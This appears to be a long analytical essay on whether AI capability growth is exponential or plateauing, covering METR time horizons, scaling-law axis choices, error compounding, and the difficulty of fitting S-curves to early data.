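In a November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues tried to measure models that were too capable for the old suite. Newsroom America reports that they added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks. Models did worse on tasks that require judgment, but METR still found exponential growth in some capabilities, which is good evidence that the earlier rise didn't depend on one set of tasks. If models had stopped improving on long, checkable tasks just as the old suite ran out of hard ones, harder tasks of that kind should have shown it.

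Comparing the pace before and after the change is harder, because a new suite can change the trend by itself. When METR moved to TH1.1 in January, it kept 155 of its 170 old tasks, some in revised form, but the doubling time since 2023 still fell from 165 days to 131. Horizons for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The two calculations used slightly different sets of models, but METR thinks the likely cause is the new tasks' slightly different mix of difficulty.

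The November tasks differ from the old ones in type as well as length, which could shift the estimates further. According to METR's note on the method's limits, horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. As with any successor benchmark, linking the two suites requires several models that score in the middle of the range on both.

A modest error in joining the two task suites can noticeably change the apparent pace over a short period. Suppose horizons really double every four months, but the new suite overstates them by a factor of 1.5. An analyst who joins the suites across a single year will find a doubling time of about 3.3 months, or about 5 months if the new suite understates horizons by the same factor. A half-month difference between the old and new doubling times would therefore be weak evidence that progress had sped up.

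The long-run trend is much less sensitive to error. Lee estimates that the time horizon grew by a factor of 5,400 from GPT-2 to GPT-5, or about 12 doublings. An error of a factor of 1.5 would add or remove only 0.6 of a doubling.

### The human times behind the estimates

Human completion times are also harder to measure for longer tasks. Lee calculates that timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and he doubts that many experienced programmers would take the job. METR already relied mostly on estimates for long tasks. It had measured human times for 6 of the 14 longest tasks in its original suite, but for only 5 of the 31 longest in TH1.1.

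The intervals don't capture a systematic error in those estimated times, because the bootstrap varies the tasks and runs. According to METR's note, the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so even an error that grows with length would barely change the overall doubling time. But Tom Cunningham, a colleague of the note's author, cautions that if METR consistently over- or underestimated the length of its long tasks, it could have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

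Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the human completion times more broadly. METR recruited its testers mainly through its employees' professional networks. It used 286 successful attempts on 97 tasks from its main collection, or about three per task. Witkin argues that such a small, socially connected sample can't represent software engineers. He also objects that METR paid the testers by the hour, so working slowly earned them more.

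The criticism of the sample is a good reason not to treat a two-hour horizon as two hours of a typical engineer's work. It matters less for the trend, because the doubling time would be the same if all the testers were too slow by the same factor.

The pay scheme rewarded testers both for working longer and for finishing quickly. Witkin reports that the fastest successful tester on a task earned a bonus equal to the hourly rate times the average time for that task. At $75 an hour and an average of four hours, an extra hour of work paid $75, while the bonus for being fastest was $300. With about three testers per task, it isn't obvious which incentive was stronger.

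The METR author's note doesn't name Witkin, but it addresses some of the same points. The author concedes that tasks have few human attempts, that top engineers would be faster than the people METR hired, and that other reasonable conventions could change the horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. For example, a failure after five hours could count as evidence that a task takes longer than that, but METR ignores failed attempts, which makes tasks look shorter. The author argues that consistency matters most, and that adding random errors to the human times hardly affected the results.

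Witkin's point about leaked answers could matter more for detecting a slowdown. About a third of the tasks in METR's main collection have public solutions, which may be in the models' training data. If newer models have memorized more of these solutions, their time horizons are inflated more than those of older models, and the chart could keep rising after real progress has slowed.

### A steep or flat last point

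Lee reports that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which came out only two months earlier. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, which puts GPT-5.2 at about six. If horizons double every four months, a new record after two months should be about 8.5 hours, so 12 hours looks like an acceleration. But the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which is compatible with no improvement, growth exactly on trend or an elevenfold jump. Both models took the same tasks, so errors in the two estimates partly cancel, and no improvement is less likely than the interval alone suggests. Lee concludes that the newer model is better by an unknown amount, and that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artifact.

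A flat last point is equally weak evidence of a plateau. If the next leading model had arrived four months after Opus 4.6 and also scored 12 hours, it would have fallen short of the 24 hours the trend predicts. But if its interval had been as wide as Opus 4.6's, 24 hours would still have been well within it.

Flat points would be much stronger evidence of a real plateau if several leading models in a row took the same suite and kept failing many tasks only a little longer than their horizons. A shortage of hard tasks couldn't explain that result, but broken tasks could. If three of the ten 16-hour tasks in the earlier example were impossible, even a perfect model would pass only seven. With a gap of 5, its estimated horizon would stay at 43 hours until someone repaired the tasks or added longer ones.

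## How the choice of axis makes progress look flat or steep

Even with enough sound tasks and no measurement error, the same results can look flat on one chart and steadily rising on another, depending on the axes.

### Power laws and the compute axis

Developers train language models to predict the next piece of a text. The loss measures how badly a model does this, so lower is better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss follows a power law in training compute: multiplying compute by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Some of their trends, which also covered model size and the amount of data, held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Their exponent for compute (C) was 0.05:

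loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of 11%. The table sets the loss at 100 for one unit of compute.

| Compute | Loss | Fall since the previous row | Fall per added unit of compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | – | – |
| 10 | 89.1 | 10.9 | 1.21 |
| 20 | 86.1 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 82.2 | 3.9 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 79.4 | 2.8 | 0.06 |

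On a linear compute axis from 0 to 100, more than half of the fall in loss happens in the first tenth of the width, so the curve drops steeply and then runs almost level to the right-hand edge, which looks like a plateau. On a logarithmic compute axis, the loss falls by 10.9 over the left half of the chart (1 to 10 units) and 9.7 over the right half (10 to 100), so the curve is almost straight. If the loss axis is logarithmic too, the curve is exactly straight.

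The location of the bend on the linear axis depends on how much compute the chart covers. If developers go on to use 10,000 units and someone redraws the chart, the curve has the same shape as before, but it now seems to flatten at 2,000 units instead of 20. So a bend on a linear compute axis isn't evidence that returns have changed.

Real loss curves also have a floor, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can bring the loss to zero. The textbook form in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is

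L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

where L∞ is the floor and A × C^(−α) is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove. The exponent of 0.05 describes the total loss. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that nearly all studies find about 0.05 when they fit a power law without a floor. Including a floor can change the exponent a lot. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), a fit of loss against model size for six models gave exponents that differed by nearly a factor of two with and without one.

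A floor on loss flattens the curve in a way that no choice of compute axis can remove. With a floor of 1 and a reducible loss that starts at 1 and shrinks as a power of compute with an exponent of 0.15, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the total loss from 2 to 1.71, or 15%. The seventh lowers it from 1.13 to 1.09, or 3%, although it still removes 29% of the remaining reducible loss. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) points out that at large enough scales the floor dominates, and all ways of dividing compute between model size and data give nearly the same loss. That plateau in loss would also be a plateau in capability only if the small remaining reductions no longer affected what models can do.

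### Returns per unit of compute and progress per year

If compute grows fivefold a year and the loss follows the simple law with an exponent of 0.05, the loss falls by about 8% every year, from 100 to 92.3, 85.1, 78.6 and 72.5. In the first year developers add 4 units of compute and the loss falls by 7.7. In the fourth they add 500 units and it falls by 6.1, so each added unit reduces the loss by about 160 times less.

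This series improves by a constant percentage each year and shows no plateau, even though its returns per unit of compute diminish steeply. Under a power law, returns diminish from the start, including in the years when progress seems fastest. Diminishing returns therefore don't show that progress has stalled, though someone who says that scaling has "hit diminishing returns" may mean that it has.

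Progress per year depends on how fast compute grows. If growth dropped from fivefold to 1.4-fold a year, the yearly fall in loss would drop from 8% to 1.7%. That would be a large slowdown, but a plateau would require compute to almost stop growing, the loss to get close to its floor, or the scaling law to fail.

### Ord's case against the logarithmic axis

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that logarithmic axes hide how much compute progress takes. In a well-known chart from Kaplan and colleagues, the loss seems to fall steadily from one corner to the other. But halving it from 6 to 3 takes a million times as much compute, because an exponent of 0.05 requires 20 doublings. The chart's axes were also fitted to the data, so any power law would have run from corner to corner.

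Ord adds that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. He says that in most fields, people would see the need for such increases as a sign that an approach was scaling badly. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed, but he thinks they don't change the exponent, so the next improvement still takes a similar multiple of compute.

His second essay, *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025), applies the argument to inference compute. When OpenAI introduced o1, it published a chart on which accuracy in mathematics rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, though the compute axis had no numbers. Ord compares this with brute force, which means running a model up to thousands of times on each problem and keeping the best answer. Brute force also gives a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis between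 scores of about 20% and 80%, so the line on OpenAI's chart is not evidence that o1 uses compute better than brute force does.

He makes a similar point about o3's results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy. The o3 model scored 76% to 88%, against 25% to 32% for the released version of o1. But high-compute o3 used over 1,000 times as much inference compute as low-compute o1, and cost about $3,000 per task. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the test. Since the two models' results didn't overlap on the compute axis, nobody could tell how much of the gain came from a better model and how much from using more compute.

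One reply is that the logarithmic axis gives the simpler description. The LessWrong post *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* points out that benchmark scores plotted against the logarithm of compute form symmetrical S-curves of about the same width, whether the test is easy or hard. On a linear axis, the curves would be lopsided, with widths roughly proportional to the compute involved. Lu (2026) argues in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* that the practical burden of scaling depends on efficiency as well as the exponent, so progress can remain economically meaningful despite diminishing returns.

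Another LessWrong post, *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series*, accepts the diminishing returns but doubts that they will stop progress. It estimates that even if investment stops growing relative to the economy, effective compute would grow tenfold every 1.6 years, because algorithms would need three times less compute each year and hardware would get 1.4 times cheaper. Under the simple law, that growth of 4.2 times a year would cut the loss by 7% a year. Ord's own figures for the recent past, with compute growing fourfold a year and algorithms improving threefold, give 12%. Progress would slow substantially, but the loss would still fall.

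Ben West raised a different objection in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), that the value of better models might also grow exponentially. OpenAI had suggested this with charts showing its compute and revenue both roughly tripling each year. Ord doubted that the extra compute caused the extra revenue, and thought it more likely that rising revenue had let the company buy more compute.

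Ord's argument is strongest as a warning about how long the trend can last, since nobody can multiply spending forever. It doesn't show, and he doesn't claim, that capability growth per year has already fallen. He calls progress over time impressive even though progress per unit of resources is not, and in the 2026 thread he expected appreciable slowing only from 2027. He also suspected that METR's time horizons would keep rising partly because of higher spending on inference. A chart of capability against time leaves out that spending, but a chart that includes cost can show that a trend is becoming unaffordable before capability growth slows.

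### The same series speeding up and slowing down

The vertical axis can change the apparent direction of a trend as well as its steepness. In this invented series, the leading model's time horizon grows every year.

| Year | Horizon | Gain in minutes | Gain in doublings | Rank of the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 minutes | – | – | 1 |
| 1 | 40 minutes | 35 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 160 minutes | 120 | 2 | 3 |
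| 3 | 320 minutes | 160 | 1 | 4 |

Progress accelerates when measured in minutes, but when measured in doublings it slows by a third and then by half. The models improve by exactly one place a year when ranked from weakest to strongest. The scales in all three columns are monotone, meaning they keep the models in the same order, and we can't tell from the data which one is right.

In an Effective Altruism Forum essay comparing the ECI with IQ, Gregory Lewis argues that AI capability has no natural scale that would show whether progress is exponential or has slowed. He says one unit on such a scale would always have to mean the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. Test scores don't work this way. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but few people would say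 50% better.

Time horizons are measured in minutes, a real unit with a real zero, but Lewis shows that treating them as units of capability still has odd consequences. If minutes measured capability directly, the rise from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to twelve for Claude Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in time horizons may partly reflect how people's completion times vary with difficulty. If the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them, a model that improves by equal steps of difficulty will show exponential growth in minutes. On METR's task suite, a model's horizon roughly doubles with every 6 percentage points added to the share of tasks it passes. So the steep curve of time horizons and the nearly straight line of the ECI could show the same progress on two different scales.

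Lewis also questions whether the 2024 acceleration on both measures amounts to two independent findings. Many benchmarks that appeared around then separated models more sharply than older ones did, and METR's suite combines very short tasks with longer ones that may also separate models more sharply. Models improving at a constant rate would then seem to speed up on both measures as they moved from one set to the other. Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive, but it is consistent with Epoch AI finding no acceleration on a metric that was a single benchmark and so involved no such move.

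His argument is persuasive against claims about the size of an advance in capability itself, but less so when the measure and purpose are stated. An employer who wants to hand over eight-hour tasks has good reason to measure progress in hours, whatever the right scale for intelligence might be.

### Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes

METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve that could rise at any rate but never fall. The curve was close to straight for most task lengths but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much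 easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the flexible curve was just fitting noise by fitting it to some groups of tasks and predicting results on the others. It scored better than the straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models the difference was too small to rule out chance. For the strongest models, the two approaches gave nearly the same success curves.

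In a simplified example, task difficulty rises by one unit with each doubling of the time humans need, except for a flat stretch between 2 and 32 minutes, where four doublings together add only one unit. If a model's ability rises by one unit every four months, its time horizon goes from 1 minute to 2, 32, 64 and then 128 minutes. An observer would see the sixteenfold jump from 2 to 32 minutes and report a burst of progress followed by a slowdown, even though ability rose steadily.

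METR's published chart has no such leap, probably because METR fits a single straight line to each model's results across all tasks, which limits the influence of the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability directly, and after rescaling, their estimates matched METR's horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996 (1 is a perfect match). METR's trend may therefore be a better record of relative ability than of the task lengths printed on its axis. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself.

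They warn that tasks longer than the current 30 hours may not follow the same straight line. If difficulty rises more steeply there, horizons will grow more slowly even if ability improves steadily. Another flat stretch would make horizons grow faster, which could hide a real slowdown in progress.

### Conclusions that survive any rescaling

Models keep the same order on every monotone scale, so a new model that beats all earlier ones on one scale beats them on every other. A record that hasn't moved for two years is also flat on every scale. An exact plateau therefore doesn't depend on the scale, but a rate near zero might. For example, moving from 99% to 99.5% is almost invisible on a percentage axis, but it halves the number of failures.

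Changing the vertical axis also doesn't affect the date when a model reached a score. If the best freely downloadable model reaches a given score one year after the best closed one, the lag is one year on any vertical scale.

A sudden change of slope still shows after any smooth rescaling. The models just before and just after the change are at almost the same level, so a new scale stretches both slopes by the same factor. If the growth rate suddenly halves, the slope halves on that date whether the chart shows minutes or doublings. A gradual bend can disappear on a new scale, because the level changes during the bend and the scale may stretch different levels by different factors.

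The remaining case is a scale that is not smooth, such as one with a join between two kinds of task. A weaker group of models, a year behind the leaders, can help distinguish a join from a real structural break, a date when a trend's slope changes. If the scale causes the bend, the weaker group's trend will bend a year later, when it reaches the same level. If something such as a chip shortage affected the whole field, both trends should bend at about the same date.

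### Small gains per step on long tasks

If a model completes each step of a task with probability p, and any error ruins the task, its chance of completing t steps is p^t. The number of steps H that it completes with probability s is then

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that succeeds on 99% of steps has a 50% chance of completing a task about 69 steps long. At 99.5% that length rises to about 138 steps, and at 99.9% to about 693. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps, but it makes the task length that the model completes half the time ten times longer.

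*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that look equal on a single step differ on long tasks. Each model had a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so failures were mistakes in carrying out a known procedure.

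Of seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, all but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. Larger models generally stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, and a single-step benchmark would have missed most of this difference.

The researchers also measured how many additions a model could make in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the formula held exactly, GPT-5 would succeed on about 99.99% of steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 99.81%, so a gap of less than 0.2 percentage points would correspond to an 18-fold difference in the number of additions.

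The formula is not exact, because it assumes that the error rate stays constant and that models never correct themselves. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, models that answered without first reasoning, even larger ones, made more mistakes later. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not. The researchers acknowledge that success on such a simple task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

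Doubling the task length requires halving the error rate per step, so compounding alone doesn't produce rapid growth. If the error rate fell only as fast as the loss in the earlier example, about 8% a year, the length would also grow by only about 8% a year. If the error rate started at 1%, doubling the length every four months would require the rate to fall to 0.5%, then 0.25%, then 0.125% within a year. Success per step would rise by 0.5, 0.25 and then 0.125 percentage points, which looks like a plateau on a percentage axis even though the length grows eightfold.

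### How people read exponential and logarithmic charts

Many readers misjudge exponential growth even when the chart is accurate. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to extend exponentially growing series shown as numbers or graphs. Often two-thirds of them gave estimates below a tenth of the correct value. Telling participants about exponential growth beforehand didn't improve their answers.

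A logarithmic axis makes exponential growth easier to draw but can be harder to read. In *The Scale of COVID-19 Graphs Affects Understanding, Attitudes, and Policy Preferences*, Romano and colleagues (2020) showed people in the United States the same COVID-19 death counts on a linear or a logarithmic axis. About 84% of those who saw the linear chart correctly identified which of two weeks had more deaths, compared with about 41% of those who saw the logarithmic one. The effect on opinions is less clear. In a Canadian experiment, Sevi and colleagues (2020) found that the choice of axis made no difference to support for confinement.

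These studies tested the general public on other subjects, so the size of the error may differ for people who follow AI. But readers can misread charts of AI progress in the same ways. In the earlier example, the doubling time lengthens from four months to seven. If that change comes after a year, a one-hour horizon reaches 8 hours by the end of the first year and 26 by the end of the second. On a linear axis, a gain of 7 hours followed by one of 18 looks like an acceleration, although the growth rate has dropped by over 40%. On a logarithmic axis, a line that rose at 45 degrees now rises at 30, a change that is easy to miss among scattered points. Printing each year's doubling time beside the line would let readers see the slowdown without judging the angle.

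## Why the start of an S-curve looks like exponential growth

A straight line on a logarithmic chart can be an exponential that will continue for decades or the first part of an S-curve that is about to flatten. Early data fit both about equally well. Such a line can't support the timing when people claim that AI progress must level off soon because all growth is S-shaped. It is also weak evidence that no limit is close.

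### How far a logistic curve falls below the exponential

The logistic curve is

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

where K is the upper limit, r the initial growth rate, t the time and t0 the date of the inflection point. Long before t0, the term e^(−r(t − t0)) is much larger than 1, so dropping the 1 hardly changes the result. That leaves the exponential that the curve follows at the start, E = K × e^(r(t − t0)). Taking reciprocals of both formulas gives a simple relation between them:

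1/y = 1/K + 1/E

Multiplying by y and rearranging gives

(E − y) / E = y / K

The left side is the fraction by which the curve falls below the exponential. It equals the share of its limit that the curve has reached, so at 10% of its limit the curve is 10% below the exponential.

Differentiating the same relation gives the relative growth rate, which is the growth per unit of time divided by the current level:

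growth rate = r × (1 − y/K)

The table applies both results to a curve that starts with a doubling time of four months.

| Share of the limit reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Delay behind the exponential | Doubling time at the current rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 0.6 months | 4.4 months |
| 30% | 30% | 2.1 months | 5.7 months |
| 50% | 50% | 4 months | 8 months |
| 75% | 75% | 8 months | 16 months |
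| 90% | 90% | 13 months | 40 months |

At the inflection point, the S-curve is at half its limit and the exponential is at the full limit, so the S-curve is exactly one doubling behind. In this case that is a four-month delay, and measurement error can easily hide it. For example, METR's 95% interval for GPT-5's time horizon spans about two doublings.

Measurement error can hide the fall in growth rate early in an S-curve. Suppose each measurement has a typical error of 15%, and an analyst calculates the growth rate from two measurements four months apart. The two errors combine to about 21%. If the true growth over those four months is a doubling, or about 69% on the same logarithmic scale, the calculated rate is typically wrong by about 30%. That is three times the actual fall in growth rate at 10% of the limit, which is only 10%.

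### Why early data leave the limit open

The early exponential can also be written as

E = (K × e^(−r × t0)) × e^(rt)

The limit K and the inflection date t0 appear only inside the first bracket, and early data determine only the value of that bracket. If K doubles and t0 moves one doubling time later, the bracket doesn't change. For example, three curves with a four-month doubling time could have limits of 100, 200 and 1,600 hours, with inflection points in months 40, 44 and 56. They would be at 3.03, 3.08 and 3.12 hours in month 20, but at 50, 67 and 94 hours by month 40.

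Statisticians call a parameter non-identifiable when different values of it predict the same data. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) calls the limit of a logistic curve non-identifiable when all the data come from far below it. Data from further up the curve contain some information about the limit, but *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) still found an "extremely wide confidence region" when it estimated the limit from the early and middle parts of a curve.

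A worked example shows roughly how wide the range of possible limits is. The true limit is 100, and the doubling time starts at four months. An analyst has ten measurements, four months apart, each with a typical random error of 15%. That error is small by AI standards, since METR's interval for o3 implies about 25%. For each possible limit, the analyst fits the closest logistic curve to the measurements, and rejects the limit if even that curve fits too badly to be explained by chance, using a test at the 95% level. The table gives the limits that are not rejected in a typical sample.

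| True level at the last measurement | Lowest limit that fits | Highest limit that fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 17 | none |
| 30 | 40 | none |
| 50 | 56 | 440 |

When the data stop at 10 or 30, a pure exponential with no limit fits well enough, but so does an S-curve whose limit leaves less than one more doubling. Data that reach the inflection point rule out unlimited exponential growth, but the remaining growth could still be anything from 12% to almost ninefold. With errors of 25%, a pure exponential would fit even these data.

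These ranges also assume that the curve is logistic, which nobody can check from early data. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes an S-curve that grows as a perfect exponential until it reaches half its limit and only then begins to slow. Even infinitely many error-free measurements before that point would contain no information about the limit. Fitting a logistic curve would still produce a limit, but as *A General Description of Growth Trends* (2022) points out, choosing that curve already implies that there is one. The fitted limit therefore isn't evidence that a limit exists.

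### Fits that put the turning point near today

Logistic curves fitted to early data tend to put the inflection point too early and the limit too low. Sandberg and colleagues found that these fits usually place the inflection point close to the present. They therefore place the limit close to twice the current level, because a logistic curve's inflection point is at half its limit. In a simulated outbreak, the estimated inflection date kept moving later as the forecast date did, until the real inflection point arrived.

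Theodore Modis, a consultant who says he has made 15,000 to 20,000 logistic fits, reports the same bias in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007). He says every fitting program makes the curve flatten as early and as low as the data allow. He compensates by fitting the data several times with different weights and keeping the highest reasonable limit. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, which he considered within the expected error.

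Someone who fitted a logistic curve to AI capability every year could therefore predict an imminent slowdown every year. This is a reason to be cautious about any such fit, including the one behind a 2026 dispute over METR's data. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating an early estimate of the limit as a lower bound, but they add that the estimate may be too high if growth slows abruptly once it starts to slow.

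### How much of the curve a forecaster needs

*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994) quantifies this uncertainty with about 35,000 fits to artificial data from logistic curves, varying the noise and the share of the curve that the data covered. Its rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half the curve and each point has an error below 10%, the estimated limit will be within 20% of the true limit with 90% confidence.

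That is much more precise than the worked example, whose ten measurements would leave a range of about 66 to 200 with 10% errors and data up to the inflection point. Four independent measurements at each date would narrow this to about 79 to 133, much closer to the rule of thumb. AI's frontier series can't supply that many points, because it gains only three a year if a new record is set every four months.

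The limit becomes much less certain when the data cover less of the curve. *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19* (Debecker and Modis, 2020) reproduces a chart from the original simulations in which the data cover only the first 20% of the curve. Among those fits, a growth rate 10% lower can accompany a limit up to twice as high. A curve that starts more slowly doesn't have to bend as much to match the latest points, so an error in the growth rate leads to a much larger error in the limit.

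*Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (Modis, 2024) reports errors for three real series: ±30% for one that covers 30% of its fitted curve, ±14% for one that covers 70% and ±2.8% for one that covers 85%. The differences don't come only from how much of the curve each series covers, because the ±14% is at 90% confidence and the others at 95%, and the data differ in quality. The ±30% looks low for so short a stretch of curve, but it comes from cumulative monthly totals, which are far more numerous and much smoother than AI records.

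Forecasters also can't observe what share of the curve their data cover, so they calculate it from the fitted limit. If that limit is too low, the data seem to cover more of the curve than they do, and the forecast seems more certain than it is. The simulations couldn't expose this problem in real forecasts because the researchers knew the true limits and had generated all the data from logistic curves.

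### A bend that may not lead to a plateau

Forecasters can test their methods on epidemics, which provide many S-curves with daily data and a well-understood mechanism. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) asked whether anyone can forecast the turning point of an epidemic while it is still growing, and their abstract begins "No, they can't." They added lockdown to a standard model of infection and fitted the model to Spain's COVID-19 cases from 1 to 29 March 2020, when growth was already slowing.

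The fitted model gave a 26% chance that Spain's lockdown was strong enough to make active cases peak, and a 74% chance that they would keep growing at a slower rate. The 95% band around the forecast included both outcomes. Active cases peaked around 18 April. This doesn't prove the forecast was wrong, since a 26% chance is not small and Spain tightened the lockdown on 30 March, the day after the data ended.

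Lockdown slows an epidemic even if it is too weak to eventually stop the growth. In that case, the epidemic moves from one exponential to a slower one, and during the change the data look much like the approach to a peak. AI trends have the same ambiguity. If the doubling time lengthens from four months to 5.7, the trend could be a logistic curve at 30% of its limit, with less than two doublings left, or it could be slowing to a new exponential that continues for many years.

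Better data would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues simulated an epidemic that the lockdown would fail to control, then fitted their model to complete, error-free data from the epidemic's growth phase. The fit still allowed a wide range of futures, including a 3% chance that the lockdown would succeed. Adding more days of data didn't always narrow the forecasts either. With Spain's real data up to the peak, the most likely forecast went wrong after about two weeks.

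An epidemic can change course within days of a new policy, so epidemic forecasts may fail sooner than forecasts of AI progress. But however quickly a curve bends, the bend is ambiguous whenever the growth rate could be falling either to a lower positive value or to zero.

### Successive S-curves

A forecaster can be right about one technology's limit and wrong about the field, because a new technology may start its own S-curve before the old one flattens. In the next example, the first technology has a limit of 1, the second 10, the third 100 and so on. Each initially doubles every four months and reaches its inflection point two years after the one before. The table shows the sum of their contributions.

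| Year | Total if new technologies keep arriving | Total if none arrives after the third |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 79 | 61 |
| 6 | 792 | 109 |
| 8 | 7,922 | 111 |

With a steady supply of new technologies, the total grows about tenfold every two years, even though each technology follows an S-curve. Once the series is under way, the total stays within about 7% of a true exponential between the dates in the table.

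The growth depends entirely on that supply and on each limit being much higher than the last. If the fourth technology never arrives, the total nearly stops growing. Yet in year 4, when the third technology is already at its inflection point, the total is only 23% below the other column, a delay of less than three months at the usual pace. Because the total can seem to be growing normally until shortly before the plateau, an observer would have to look at which new technologies are in development.

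Modis's 2007 paper recommends that a new process be 3% complete when the old one is about 90% complete, which he found gives the smoothest succession. Real technologies don't keep to such a schedule. American oil production, for instance, was about 80% of the way through a conventional S-curve in 2008, when shale oil began a second one and total output rose again.

In the world's energy mix, the succession stalled. For over a century, the main energy sources had entered and left the market along regular S-curves. In 1987 the physicist Cesare Marchetti published a chart of this pattern that included a hypothetical future source combining solar power and nuclear fusion. In a 2024 paper, Modis added data up to 2017 and found that coal and natural gas began to leave their expected paths in the mid-1960s. He puts nuclear power's share in 2018 at only 4.6%. Coal, oil, gas and hydropower supplied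 about 95%, and their growth kept the total rising. The end of a succession therefore doesn't always mean an immediate plateau.

In AI, the shift from scaling to inference-time compute that the AI100 panel describes may be a succession of this kind. But a successor that works now doesn't guarantee another later. The capabilities of AI methods also don't simply add up as in the table, because a reasoning model builds on the training that came before it.

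### When an early call is justified

A forecaster can identify an S-curve early if the limit is known from evidence other than the curve itself. In the worked example, if the analyst already knew that growth was logistic with a limit of 100, the ten measurements up to 30 would date the inflection point to within about a month and a half either way. Even if the data stopped at 10, the margin would be less than two months. When the limit was unknown, the analyst could not rule out endless growth from the same data.

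The limit has to be the level at which growth actually stops, not just a number it can't exceed. An epidemic can't infect more people than the population contains, but it usually stops well before that. Sandberg and colleagues give the standard formula for a simple epidemic, in which the share that must be infected to reach herd immunity is 1 − 1/R0, where R0 is the number of people each case infects at the start. That share is 33% if R0 is 1.5 and 67% if R0 is 3. Early in an outbreak of a new disease, the range of plausible R0 values may include both.

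A carefully audited benchmark has a known ceiling, so an S-curve fitted to its scores can reasonably predict when the benchmark will saturate. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon have no known upper limit to put in the S-curve formula.

Knowing the mechanism can also help. Sandberg and colleagues simulated a logistic curve with a limit of 1 and took five noisy measurements before the inflection point, the last at 27% of the limit. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate of the limit was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. Both methods had an advantage, because the researchers started by assuming that the limit was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, a range centered on the true value.

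The mechanism must also cover what happens later. In another simulation, Sandberg and colleagues divided a population into groups of 10% and 90%, with different immunity levels and incubation periods. Two quite different sets of these values produced the same case numbers for 18 days, then very different ones. The early cases contained almost no information about the larger group, so an observer would have needed to study that group directly, for example by testing its immunity.

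The nearest equivalent for AI is evidence about inputs. If developers could not keep increasing compute, and better algorithms could not make up the difference, we would have reason to expect a slowdown even if the capability curve had not yet bent.

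## The 2026 dispute over a sigmoid fitted to METR's data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons and found that its inflection point had already passed. They offered this as a "competing hypothesis" to METR's exponential trend. By May, METR had measured a model with a horizon at least three times the curve's upper limit.

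### One sigmoid, then two

Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the measured horizons of the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They chose the curve that minimized the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the curve and the measurements. Its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. METR's researchers had also considered a sigmoid but put the inflection point far in the future.

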